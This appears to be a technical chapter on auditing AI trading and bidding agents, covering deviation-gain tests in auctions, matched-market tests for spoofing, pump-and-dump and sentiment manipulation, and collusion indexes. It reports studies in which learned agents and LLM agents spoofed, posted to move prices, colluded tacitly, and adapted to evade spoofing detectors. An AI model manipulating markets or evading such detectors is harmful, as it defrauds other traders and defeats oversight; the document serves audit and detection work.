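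Here U(v, b) is the average profit from bidding b with value v, given how the rivals bid, and β(v) is the agent's actual bid.

Take a first-price auction with three bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium each bids two-thirds of its value. If both rivals do this, a bid of b beats each of them with probability 1.5b and beats both with probability (1.5b)², as long as b is no more than 2/3. An agent with a value of 0.6 therefore earns on average

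(0.6 − b) × (1.5b)²

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if it wins | Average profit | Loss compared with best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.061 | 16% |
| 0.40 | 36% | 0.20 | 0.072 | – |
| 0.45 | 46% | 0.15 | 0.068 | 5% |
| 0.51 | 59% | 0.09 | 0.053 | 27% |
| 0.60 | 81% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

An agent that bids 0.51 has a deviation gain of about 0.019, which is 27% of the profit it could make. The truthful bid is the worst in the table. GPT-4o's average first-price bid, 82% of value, would lose 18% against these rivals.

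The auditor can calculate the gain separately for each value, which Pieroth and Sandholm call ex interim, or average it over all values, which they call ex ante. The average can hide a serious fault. For example, an agent might bid optimally when its value is above 0.3 but bid its full value otherwise. It would earn nothing in 30% of auctions, yet its average deviation gain would be less than 1% of the profit available, because low values bring little profit. An auditor who expects the agent to bid mostly on low-value items should look at the gain for each value.

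If no agent in a market has a deviation gain above ε, the agents' strategies form an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium. The auditor has to check every agent to establish this. A small ε doesn't guarantee that bids are close to the exact equilibrium. In the table, a bid of 0.45 is 12.5% too high but reduces profit by only 5%.

### Training a better bidder

For a learned policy in a realistic market there is usually no formula for U. The most flexible approach is to train another agent to find a better strategy. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026), a study of electricity markets, does it as follows:

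1. Fix the policies of all the other agents and turn off their random experimentation.
2. Train a replacement for the audited agent, as the only learner in the market, to maximise that agent's profit.
3. Run the market with the original agent and again with the replacement.
4. Subtract the original's average profit from the replacement's.

Apart from sampling error, the measured gain is a lower bound on how much the agent could gain by bidding differently. A weak training run may miss the best strategy, so a gain near zero can mean either that the agent already bids well or that the search was poor.

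Another version of the test freezes the audited agent and trains an opponent against it. This measures how much a rival could take from the agent, which is different from how much the agent could gain by bidding otherwise. The two are closely related in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and much of the evidence about the method comes from such games.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained opponents against fixed players whose true weaknesses they could calculate, in poker and other games. In small games the trained opponent recovered 86–99.6% of the possible gain. In a much larger poker game it recovered 99% against a player that moved at random, but only 69% against one that always called. A simple hand-written search recovered 99% against the player that always called, but only 65% against the random one. An auditor should therefore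 run several kinds of search and report the largest gain found.

Matches against a strong opponent are a poor way to measure how much an agent could lose. In a small poker game, one learned agent lost an average of 0.72 per game to a near-optimal player. An opponent chosen to exploit it could have won about 2.4 per game, roughly as much as such an opponent could win from a random player. The near-optimal player's strategy was safe against everyone but not tailored to this agent's mistakes.

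An auditor can find the smallest gain the search can detect by testing it on policies with known faults. Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, did this for takeover auctions in which each bidder has noisy estimates of a company's value. Naboulsi mixed an equilibrium strategy with random bidding in different proportions to produce policies whose true gains from deviating could be calculated. The trained search measured a true gain of 0.900 as 0.903 and one of 0.043 as 0.039, but one of 0.020 as only 0.011. A reading of zero therefore meant a gain below about 0.04. This limit rose to about 0.10 when each bidder had three estimates instead of one. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) found similarly close agreement between measured and true gains in auctions with several rounds of bidding.

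Naboulsi then used the search in an auction with eight estimates per bidder, which was too large for an exact calculation. The search found a gain of 0.071 against a naive bidder that ignored the winner's curse, and none against two trained bidders. This is good evidence that the trained bidders were harder to exploit. But the paper's claim that their gain is well below 0.071 is too strong, because the search was already unreliable below 0.10 with only three estimates per bidder.

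### Searching a grid of bids

In a sealed-bid auction the auditor can often test alternative bids directly. Pieroth and Sandholm's method needs only samples of the rivals' bids, so it works even if the auditor can't see the rivals' policies:

1. Collect a large sample of rival bids.
2. Choose a grid of possible values and a grid of possible bids.
3. For each value, calculate what every bid on the grid would have earned on average against the sample.
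4. Subtract the average profit of the bid that the agent actually makes at that value.
5. Take the largest difference over all values and bids, and add an allowance for error.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example has a value of 0.6 and bids 0.51, and in ten sampled auctions the highest rival bids are 0.15, 0.26, 0.33, 0.39, 0.45, 0.49, 0.54, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.65. The agent's bid wins six times and earns 0.054 on average. Among bids in multiples of 0.1, the best is 0.40, which wins four times and earns 0.080 on average. The estimated gain is therefore 0.026, compared with a true gain of 0.019. Ten samples are too few for a reliable estimate, and picking the best of many noisy averages tends to overstate the gain.

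Testing only the bids on the grid can also miss a gain, because profit jumps whenever a bid passes a rival's. If the highest rival bid were always 0.41, the best bid on the grid would be 0.50, which would earn 0.10, while a bid of 0.42 would earn 0.18. A fine grid is reliable only if the rivals' bids are spread out enough that few fall between any two neighbouring grid points.

Pieroth and Sandholm prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate plus the allowance is an upper bound on the true gain with high probability. The bidders' values must not bunch at particular points, and bids must rise smoothly with value, neither too steeply nor too gradually. The proof fails if bidders make the same bid over a range of values, as they may when there is a minimum price or a budget limit. It would also fail for agents that favour round numbers. If the market permits only certain prices, the auditor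 can avoid this problem by testing every permitted bid, which removes the error from the bid grid.

The guarantee also requires a very large sample. For n bidders and N samples, with profits scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the part of the allowance that covers sampling error is

4√[(2d/N) ln(eN/d)] + 2√[(2/N) ln(2n/δ)]

where e is about 2.718, d measures the complexity of the profit function, and δ is the accepted chance that this part of the bound fails. With three bidders, δ = 0.01 and d as low as 2, the allowance is:

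| Samples | Allowance for sampling error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.037 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.004 |

No bidder in the example can earn more than 0.33 on average, so a bound based on 10,000 samples is almost useless. Collecting a hundred million samples is practical when the rivals are scripts or small networks, but not when every bid requires a call to a language model. In that case, the auditor can split a smaller sample, choose the best alternative bid on one half and measure its gain on the other. This avoids the upward bias and gives an ordinary confidence interval for that bid's gain, but it doesn't give an upper bound on what the agent could gain from other bids.

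The method so far assumes that bidders' values are independent. In financial markets they are often related, so an agent can infer something about its rivals' likely bids from its own value. Pieroth and Sandholm deal with this by grouping samples in which the agent had similar information. This bounds only the average gain, and the auditor must also know how much the rivals' behaviour varies within each group, which is hard to calculate.

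### Common errors in these tests

Software that extracts bids from a language model's replies can pick out the wrong number. In Albayaydh and Zhao's first run, the software took the first number in each reply, which was sometimes the label of a reasoning step. This made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was. Requiring the model to put its bid in a separate field prevents most such mistakes, but the auditor should still read the replies behind the largest deviations.

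The clock auction logs in *Engineering Simplicity* listed bidders in the order they left, and an early analysis that assumed a fixed order overstated the stronger models' errors about tenfold. Clock auction logs also omit the price at which the winner would have left, because the auction ends first. That leaves only losers' deviations to measure. Losers tend to have lower values, so their deviations are smaller if the agent shades by a fixed percentage. A fair comparison with sealed bids should therefore use only losing bidders in both formats.

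Missing or partial answers can make an agent's score look perfect. Shah and colleagues report a deviation of 0.00% for Claude 3.5 Haiku in one clock format, but from only two usable bids. GPT-5 mini produced no clock bids at all, because it stated the best strategy instead of going through the steps. *Engineering Simplicity* found a similar problem in a school-matching task that asked a series of yes-or-no questions instead of requesting a full ranking. The usual error score was zero for every model, since it compared only the few schools a student had ranked. When the researchers checked each answer, they found that Claude had made 16 errors in 194 decisions. Auditors should report how many answers they requested, how many were usable and what happened to the rest.

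Repeating a test with the same values adds little information. About 40% of the sealed-bid plans in *Engineering Simplicity* were exact duplicates of another plan by the same model for the same value and prompt. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had language models set minimum prices as sellers in second-price auctions and found correlations above 0.99 between repeated runs. Thirty bids at a value of 90 may therefore give little more information than one. Using the same number of tests on thirty different values is better, including very low values, very high values and some that are not round numbers.

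The choice of rivals can hide a fault or create one. If two rivals in the first-price example always bid 0.50, the agent's bid of 0.51 earns 0.09 and a bid of 0.40 earns nothing, so the agent looks excellent even though it lost 27% against equilibrium rivals. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction, any bid above 65 would have won at the same price if the rivals had bid their values, so even Llama 3.1 8B's careless bids would have cost it nothing. The auditor should measure the gain both against rivals the agent is likely to meet and against rivals whose bids often fall close to its own.

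The score must also match the agent's objective. Naboulsi's main tests scored each bidder by its profit minus its rival's, so that standard methods for two-player games would apply. Under that score, a bidder that already owned 40% of the target company bid 2.27 on average, compared with 2.03 for one that owned none. When both bidders maximised only their own profit, the stake had almost no effect on the equilibrium bid. An auditor who judged an ordinary profit-maximising agent against the bids from the main tests would wrongly conclude that it bid too low.

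## Testing whether an agent manipulates prices

A manipulator profits from moving an asset's price or changing what others believe about it, rather than from knowing something about the asset's value or providing a service such as standing ready to buy and sell. Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling those orders. In a pump-and-dump, a trader pushes up the price of something it holds, by buying more or spreading exaggerated claims, and then sells to the buyers this attracts. Benchmark manipulation means trading to shift a published reference price that other contracts depend on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which a reinforcement learner trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a benchmark.

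### Intent and what can stand in for it

US law defines spoofing as making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. Investigators of a human trader can look for messages or instructions that reveal a plan, but a Q-learner's table holds only estimates of what each action will earn, and its builder may have asked only for profit. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) notes that the US futures regulator does not count reckless trading as spoofing, so an agent that learned to spoof by accident might not break the rule. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) cites a legal article by Scopino suggesting that the builder may escape responsibility too.

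An auditor can test an agent's behaviour by checking whether an order would still be worth placing if nobody reacted to it. An honest bid pays off when someone sells to the bidder, whereas a spoofing bid is useless if other traders can't see it. The test shows what the agent's profit depends on, though it doesn't establish what anyone intended.

Frequent cancellation is weak evidence of manipulation because honest market makers cancel and replace their orders whenever the price moves. A test based on cancellation rates alone would flag most of them.

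### A round trip in numbers

A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding. Suppose an asset is worth 100, each share bought or sold moves the price by 1, and every order trades halfway between the prices before and after it. An agent with no information buys four shares, which moves the price from 100 to 104 and costs 408. Trend followers see the rise and buy three shares, moving the price to 107. The agent then sells its four shares at an average of 105, receives 420 and makes a profit of 12.

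Compare this with an informed trader who buys the same four shares because it knows that good news is coming. The news moves the price to 110, whatever the followers have done, and the trader sells at an average of 108. An auditor can rerun both cases with one feature of the market switched off:

| | Normal market | Followers don't react | Agent's orders don't move the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of the uninformed agent | 12 | 0 | 0 |
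| Profit of the informed trader | 24 | 24 | 40 |

The informed trader would earn more if its orders didn't move the price, because it pays for that movement when it buys and again when it sells. The uninformed agent profits only from that movement. The followers paid an average of 105.50 for shares worth 100 and lost 16.50 in total, which is more than the agent gained. The difference went to whoever took the other side of the trades.

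Real results will be less clear-cut. An honest investor may also gain a little when others copy its purchases, so the auditor should report how much of the profit disappears in each rerun. If the profit shrinks but stays positive when followers stop reacting, that is much weaker evidence of manipulation than if it falls to zero or becomes a loss.

### Matched markets

The reruns above keep the agent's policy fixed and compare its profits. An auditor who can retrain the agent can also compare its behaviour, by training one copy in a market where manipulation can pay and another in a market that is identical except that it can't. The change needed depends on the suspected fault:

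| Suspected behaviour | Market where it can pay | Matched market |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Others see waiting orders | Waiting orders are hidden |
| Pump-and-dump by trading | Some traders buy after price rises | The same traders react only to prices from a run without the agent |
| Pump-and-dump by posting | Other traders read the agent's posts | The agent writes posts, but nobody receives them |
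| Benchmark manipulation | The agent holds contracts tied to the benchmark | It holds none |

The test then takes five steps:

1. Put a scripted manipulator and a scripted honest trader in the first market. Both should make money, so that the agent has a real choice.
2. Check that the manipulator's advantage disappears in the matched market.
3. Train several copies of the agent in each market, using the same random draws in both.
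4. Compare the size of their orders, how far those are from the current price, how often they trade, and what the agent does just before and after it cancels them.
5. List the round trips, and rerun them with the followers' reactions and then the agent's own price impact switched off.

A large difference in step 4 means the agent's behaviour depends on being able to mislead others. If the agent cancels 90% of its orders in both markets, it is probably updating its quotes. An auditor who can't retrain the agent has to rely on the fixed-policy reruns, because an already trained policy may keep placing misleading orders even where nobody sees them.

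### Early experiments

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a spoofer as a player on a small grid. Each square stands for a stage in the growth of a portfolio, and a blocked square means the trader can't find anyone to trade with. Honest actions buy or sell, while manipulative ones can also move the block. An algorithm works out the best route to the highest growth. When honest and manipulative trades cost the same, manipulation was an optimal choice in most squares. From one square it reached the goal in two moves, while the honest route took four. A fine that raised the cost of manipulation from 1 to 4.53 eliminated it. Making manipulation unreliable worked less well, because it remained an optimal choice in some squares even when it succeeded only 10% of the time.

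The model shows when an agent would choose manipulation that someone has built into its list of actions, but not whether an agent would discover manipulation itself. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also accept that manipulation might not be optimal on other grids.

Mizuta gave his agent no strategies. Instead, a genetic algorithm searched for a profitable list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. It scored 10,000 lists by their profit in a simulated market, kept the best 400, and recombined and altered these to make new ones, repeating the process for 1,500 generations. When the agent's trades moved the price, the agent using the best list bought early, waited while other traders pushed the price further up, and then sold. When its trades did not affect the price, as in a test on historical data, it mostly bought shares that were cheap relative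 to their value.

This comparison is a good matched test, but Mizuta ran the whole procedure only once. Every simulation used the same random draws, so the lists were fitted to one market history. Prices were also unusually easy to move, because the market's 900 ordinary traders gave past price changes, on average, 100 times as much weight as the asset's value.

An agent trained only on historical prices has no chance to learn that its own trades move the price. That protection ends if the agent keeps learning after deployment.

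### Spoofing and a spoofing detector

Byrd tested whether a Q-learner would discover spoofing in the ABIDES simulator described earlier. The market contained 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast traders who used it to predict prices. In this market, a scripted honest trader earned $517 a day and a scripted spoofer earned $48,627. Byrd also trained a neural network to recognise spoofing by scoring each sequence of 20 consecutive orders and cancellations from 0 to 1.

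One Q-learner could only buy or sell immediately, which made spoofing impossible. An unconstrained learner could also place waiting orders and cancel them. Two guided learners had the same freedom, but the detector steered them away from spoofing. For one of these, a high score reduced the reward for a profitable sale. For the other, it reduced the chance of choosing any action that would make the recent sequence look like spoofing. The last column below combines Byrd's average results for the ten traders who used the order book:

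| Agent | Daily profit | Detector score | Combined daily loss of the ten traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted honest trader | $517 | 0.000 | $13,000 |
| Learner unable to spoof | $405 | 0.000 | $14,000 |
| Unconstrained learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | $7.0 million |
| Learner guided through its reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $790,000 |
| Learner guided through its choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $770,000 |

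The unconstrained learner learned to spoof although its only goal was profit. It kept less than 1% of what the ten traders lost, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 other traders. An auditor who looked only at the learner's profit would therefore greatly underestimate the harm.

Byrd concludes that the guided learners earned good profits without learning to spoof, but the table supports a more cautious conclusion. The guided learners had low detector scores, but they earned about 40 times as much as the honest trader, and the ten traders lost more than 50 times as much with them as with the honest trader. The guided learners may have exploited those traders' reactions in ways that don't resemble the detector's examples. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can prevent only behaviour the detector recognises. Rerunning the guided learners with their waiting orders hidden from the ten traders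 would show how much of their profit depended on those reactions.

The detector missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms in a test set of about 522,000 sequences, but its task was easy. Every example of spoofing came from the same scripted agent, and knowing only whether each action was an order or a cancellation was almost enough to identify that agent. This suggests that the honest traders in this market rarely cancelled orders in the same way, whereas market makers on a real exchange routinely cancel orders that way. Before relying on such a detector, an auditor should test it on honest market makers and on manipulators that its builder didn't script.

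Agents can also adapt to a detector. *Multi-Agent Risks* cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing strategy changed to avoid successive detectors but became less effective in the process. An auditor should therefore use a detector score to choose which episodes to examine, and measure the effect on other traders separately. The auditor shouldn't clear an agent on a low score alone, especially if the same detector was used to train it.

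### Round trips without followers

Manipulation can be profitable even without trend followers if large orders move the price less per share than small ones. Suppose each trade fills at the average of the prices before and after it. An agent buys four shares one at a time, and each purchase raises the price by 1, from 100 to 104, for a total cost of 408. If selling all four shares in one order lowers the price by only 2, the sale brings in 412, for a profit of 4. If the sale lowered the price by 4, the profit would be zero. Switching off the agent's own price impact would reveal this fault, but switching off the trend followers would not.

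*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) trained a deep reinforcement learner in a market with this weakness. The learner traded for 21 periods and had to hold nothing at the end. The paper compared it with traders who knew the correct price formula but had to estimate its parameters from 500 or 5,000 ordinary orders, and with a trader who knew both the formula and its parameters. The table gives average profits over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money. For the traders who had to estimate the parameters, the profits are also averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

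| Trader | Low volatility (0.0020) | Medium (0.0030) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Estimates from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Estimates from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Reinforcement learner, 500 training episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At medium volatility, 500 orders gave an estimate of 0.79 for an exponent whose true value was 0.1, and strategies based on such estimates lost far more than a perfectly informed trader could gain. The learner avoided these losses by never estimating the formula. Its profits were small, but statistically significant at low and medium volatility. With 5,000 orders and low volatility, the trader who estimated the formula did better than the learner.

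No method made a significant profit at high volatility, the level that Tsaknaki and colleagues based on Microsoft's share price. But 1,000 runs were too few to rule out manipulation by the learner. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting an average profit of 11 with that much variation would take about 14,000 runs. An auditor can avoid most of this noise in a simulated market, where the random price shocks are known, by multiplying each shock by the agent's holding at that moment and subtracting the results from the agent's profit.

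Another problem is that Tsaknaki and colleagues' reward credits the learner with the price of every share it buys, and the learner must sell whatever it still holds in the last period. A learner that simply collected this reward would buy for 20 periods and then sell, which is the strategy it learned. When they reversed the sign, it sold first. The strategy may therefore reflect the reward and the forced sale more than any discovery that round trips are profitable.

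Testing the learner in a matched market, with price impact proportional to order size and the other parameters unchanged, could settle whether it is responding to an opportunity for manipulation. Every round trip in that market would lose money on average, so a learner that still bought for 20 periods and then sold would not be responding to such an opportunity. Tsaknaki and colleagues do not report this test, so their study is better evidence about the cost of estimation error than about what the learner discovered.

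### Manipulation through posts

An agent that can both trade and write may also be able to move prices through what it writes. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, connected a deep reinforcement learner to a small Llama language model. At each step the learner chose a trade and a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the language model wrote a social media post in that mood. A second trader bought or sold according to the overall mood of the posts it read. Both traded in a simulator that also replayed real orders for eight stocks and one fund, on five days.

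The learner made an average of $533 a day in the control market, where it traded without posting, and $803 a day when its posts reached the second trader, about 50% more. Profits rose for seven of the nine securities. The learner was instructed only to maximise its reward and was not told what the mood setting did.

That is suggestive but weak evidence. Profits varied so much that the $270 difference has a standard error of about $200, if the 180 runs in each market are treated as independent, so it could easily be chance. Comparing the two markets day by day would be more precise. The second trader also lost only about $2.50 a day more when it received the posts, so nearly all the extra profit must have come from the replayed orders, which can't react to anything. Byrd reports results only for the periods on which the learner trained, and the second trader never learned to give the posts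 less weight.

An auditor can test for this kind of manipulation more directly by comparing the agent's posts with its holdings. If the posts turn positive after the agent buys and negative before it buys, and this pattern disappears in copies trained in a market where nobody receives the posts, the agent is using them to benefit its trades. A false statement in a post is not enough to show manipulation, because the language model in this experiment sometimes invented facts unrelated to the learner's position.

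### Agents that plan

A basic Q-learner reacts to what has worked before. A planning agent also predicts how its current actions will change the market it faces later. This matters for a scheme that loses money at first. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes Dou's work with Goldstein and Yan Ji on whether several planning agents can carry out such a scheme together. Their market contains a few informed speculators, investors who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct the price.

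Coordinating is difficult for two reasons. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. Before the price has risen far, the others can do little to punish a speculator that doesn't join in. Reinforcement learners with planning modules nevertheless learned, without communicating, to buy together, push the price well above the asset's value and then unwind their positions. They coordinated by responding to price thresholds. Goldstein reports that basic Q-learners, which the team used in its earlier work on collusion, behaved differently in the same setting.

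These price rises began with real good news, so the speculators' first purchases looked like ordinary informed trading. In the example he shows, they then pushed the price beyond what the news justified and gradually brought it back, at the expense of the trend followers. An auditor should therefore measure how much the agents keep buying after the price exceeds the asset's value, and who holds the asset when the price falls.

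The result also affects which agents an auditor tests. Clearing a simple learner is weak evidence that a planning agent built for the same job won't manipulate prices, and testing one copy alone would miss a scheme that requires several copies. Dou reports that the destabilising strategies emerged when trend following was strong, so the auditor should also vary the number of trend followers.

A bubble alone doesn't prove manipulation. During the bubbles in *Dissecting AI Trading*, the language models' written reasoning was about following momentum. An agent that mistakenly expects a rise to continue isn't relying on its own orders to cause the rise, so switching off its price impact should leave its profit unchanged or higher, as it did for the informed trader in the example. A manipulator's profit should disappear without price impact.

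### Markets built so that manipulation pays

All these experiments took place in markets where someone could be misled or the price formula had a weakness. Mizuta's traders gave enormous weight to past price changes. In the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, an order ten times as large moved the price only 1.3 times as far, compared with about three times under the square-root law described earlier. A fair objection is that an agent trained to maximise profit will find whatever profit the designer has put there. Tsaknaki and colleagues say that reinforcement learning doesn't create manipulation where none exists.

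The objection is strong against claims about how often learned agents manipulate real markets, but weaker against an audit, because an audit has to create an opportunity to manipulate prices to see whether the agent takes it. Real markets offer such opportunities too. Byrd's 2022 paper cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange, and 16 spoofing cases that the US futures regulator filed and resolved in 2020.

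A positive result therefore shows that the agent, or one trained the same way, will manipulate prices under the stated conditions, and that nothing in its objective or limits prevents it. The auditor can vary the conditions to judge how much this matters. For example, an agent that starts to manipulate only when trend followers make up 60% of trading would be less worrying than one that starts at 5%. The firm can compare this threshold with estimates of trend followers' share of trading in its own markets.

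Besides the exaggerated price impact in some simulators, the auditor has to account for scripted followers, which never learn to ignore a manipulator. Replacing these followers with traders that keep learning shows how long the agent's profit lasts.

A test that finds no manipulation is evidence that the agent doesn't manipulate prices only if the scripted manipulator made money in the same market and the agent could see and do what the deployed version can. Byrd's restricted learner had a perfect detector score because it could not place and cancel a waiting order. If the deployed agent has the same restriction, the auditor should check that the restriction works and attribute the result to it, because the learner might spoof without it.

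## Measuring collusion by prices and profits

An audit for collusion starts by measuring how far rivals' prices, orders or profits are from the competitive level. A collusion index puts this distance on a scale from the competitive benchmark (0) to the cartel benchmark (1):

index = (observed − competitive) / (cartel − competitive)

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) applies this formula to traders' profits. An auditor can also apply it to prices or order sizes, but the result may be quite different.

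### The index with two traders

Take the earlier Kyle market with two informed traders, a fixed price response of 0.47 and noise trading that varies as much as the asset's value. Suppose the asset is undervalued by 1 and the auditor sees each trader buy 0.62:

| | Competition | Observed | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order per trader | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Average profit per trader | 0.236 | 0.258 | 0.265 |
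| Share of the mispricing that trading corrects | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| Index by order size | 0 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Index by profit | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |

By order size the traders are halfway to a cartel, and by profit three-quarters of the way. Joint profit peaks at the cartel order and is nearly flat around it, so most of the extra profit comes from the first half of the reduction in orders. When both traders place the same order in this market,

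index by profit = 1 − (1 − index by order size)²

An audit report should therefore state which version it uses.

The cartel earns only 9/8 of the competitive profit, so small errors in measuring profit have a large effect on the index. Overstating profit by 3% adds 0.24 to the index. Profits also depend on noise traders' luck. If values and noise are normally distributed, the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 2,300 periods just to tell a full cartel from competition. Order sizes don't depend on that luck, so in a test market, where the auditor knows the asset's value, it is better to record the orders and calculate the average profit they would produce.

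The auditor should also calculate the index for each trader separately. In the earlier example, one trader buys 0.53 and the other buys 0.80. Their profits of 0.20 and 0.30 give indexes of −1.25 and 2.1, but the index for their average profit is 0.44, which looks like moderate collusion even though one trader is taking advantage of the other.

### Agents that set prices

Dou and colleagues took their index from an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), who had Q-learners set prices for competing sellers. The learners learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had programmed them to collude. The result's practical relevance was uncertain because such learners need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them.

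Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

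The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Agents told not to take actions that undermine profitability earned close to the monopoly profit and sometimes charged more than the monopoly price. Agents told that pricing below a competitor usually sells more charged less, but still more than the competitive price. Agents with either prompt answered correctly when asked whether a lower price would sell more, so missing information does not explain the difference.

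The table shows average results over the last 50 periods, with indexes calculated from the published averages:

| Agents | Price | Index by price | Profit per seller | Index by profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0 | 22.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4, prompt mentions undercutting | 1.69 | 0.5 | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4, same prompt, but prefers earlier profit | 1.69 | 0.5 | 28.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt stresses profitability | 1.79 | 0.7 | 27.2 | 0.4 |
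| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 1 | 33.8 | 1 |

Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit made almost no difference, although it should have weakened any motive to keep prices high for future profit. GPT-5.2 had the higher price index and the lower profit index. This can happen when the two sellers charge different prices or when some prices are above the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked it for a new price. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. This is good evidence that the notes affect prices, but each change is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

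When one seller had the profitability prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

The same team ran first-price auctions in which two GPT-4 agents valued the item equally. When the agents were told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, each earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. When they were told instead that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6%. This one-sentence difference in the prompt lowered the seller's revenue by almost a quarter. A cartel that always bid zero would earn each bidder 50% of the value on average, so the profit indexes are 0.23 and 0.01.

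### Informed traders

Dou and colleagues studied a market closer to finance. In each period, two informed speculators learn the value of an asset that expires at the end of the period. They trade alongside noise traders and a group of investors who ignore news and buy more when the price falls below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price to limit both its inventory and its pricing errors, and keeps re-estimating its price rule from recent data. Each speculator is a tabular Q-learner that sees the current value, the previous value and the previous price, and chooses among 15 order sizes. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each market, each until the learners' strategies had not changed for a million periods.

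With little noise and many investors who ignore news, the profit index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The index fell as noise increased, then rose again when noise became very large. Dou and colleagues attribute the high values at low noise and at very high noise to different causes.

When noise is low, the previous price shows whether the speculators traded heavily. Early in training, when both act at random, large orders earn the most on average, so both learn to place them. These orders move the price a lot and reduce profits. After a modest price move, a large order still earns more in the current period, but it leads to the row of the table for large price moves, where estimates are low. The estimate for placing a large order after a modest move therefore keeps falling until it is below the estimate for a small order. Once both speculators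 place small orders, price moves stay modest, so they keep placing small orders. After a large price move, both still place large orders. This is a price-trigger strategy, in which an unusual price sets off a period of tougher competition.

A control experiment supports this explanation. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the learners, the low-noise index fell to zero. The learners could therefore reach the competitive outcome, and they needed the previous price to avoid it.

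When noise is high, the learners give up on large orders too early. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average, with each result either −20 or 40, while a small order earns either 7 or 11. Suppose also that the learner starts with correct estimates of 10 and 9, has a step size of 0.1, and ignores future profit. One bad result cuts its estimate for the large order to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20), or 7. The learner then switches to the small order, whose estimate can never fall below 7, and returns to the large order only if it experiments at random. A good result would have raised the estimate for the large order to 13, but the learner would have kept placing large orders, and later results would have corrected the estimate. Underestimates caused by bad luck therefore last longer than overestimates caused by good luck, especially for large orders, whose profits vary most.

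Each learner could earn more by placing larger orders, and its rival would not react. The small orders are a mistake that raises profits because both learners make it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence". Artificial stupidity also occurs at low noise if few investors ignore news, because prices then reveal too little about past orders to support triggers.

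Both mechanisms lead agents to place smaller orders, which makes prices less informative, increases mispricing and reduces liquidity. Smaller orders have these effects whatever the reason for them, so the effects are not evidence of which mechanism is at work.

The amount of noise also determines whose losses fund the speculators' profits. Each speculator earned about 54 in both the low-noise and high-noise markets. At low noise, nearly all of that came from the investors who ignore news. At high noise, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

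The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. In a conference discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) doubts that real traders would train for so long and points out that market conditions would probably change in the meantime. This is a serious objection to using the results as a forecast, but it is weaker for agents that a firm trains in a simulator before deployment.

### Whether to call it collusion

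Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion". He argues that the word means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, yet the paper's own abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour: traders collude if they earn more than the competitive profit and each could gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. They argue that such trading has "similar anti-competitive outcomes" to ordinary collusion, while current enforcement looks for communication or shared intent.

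In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) explains that tacit collusion between companies is lawful, even though it has the same effects as an agreement, because any ban would also deter efficient behaviour. For example, companies' prices may move together just because each company is responding independently to the same news. Sethi argues that this justification does not extend to algorithms.

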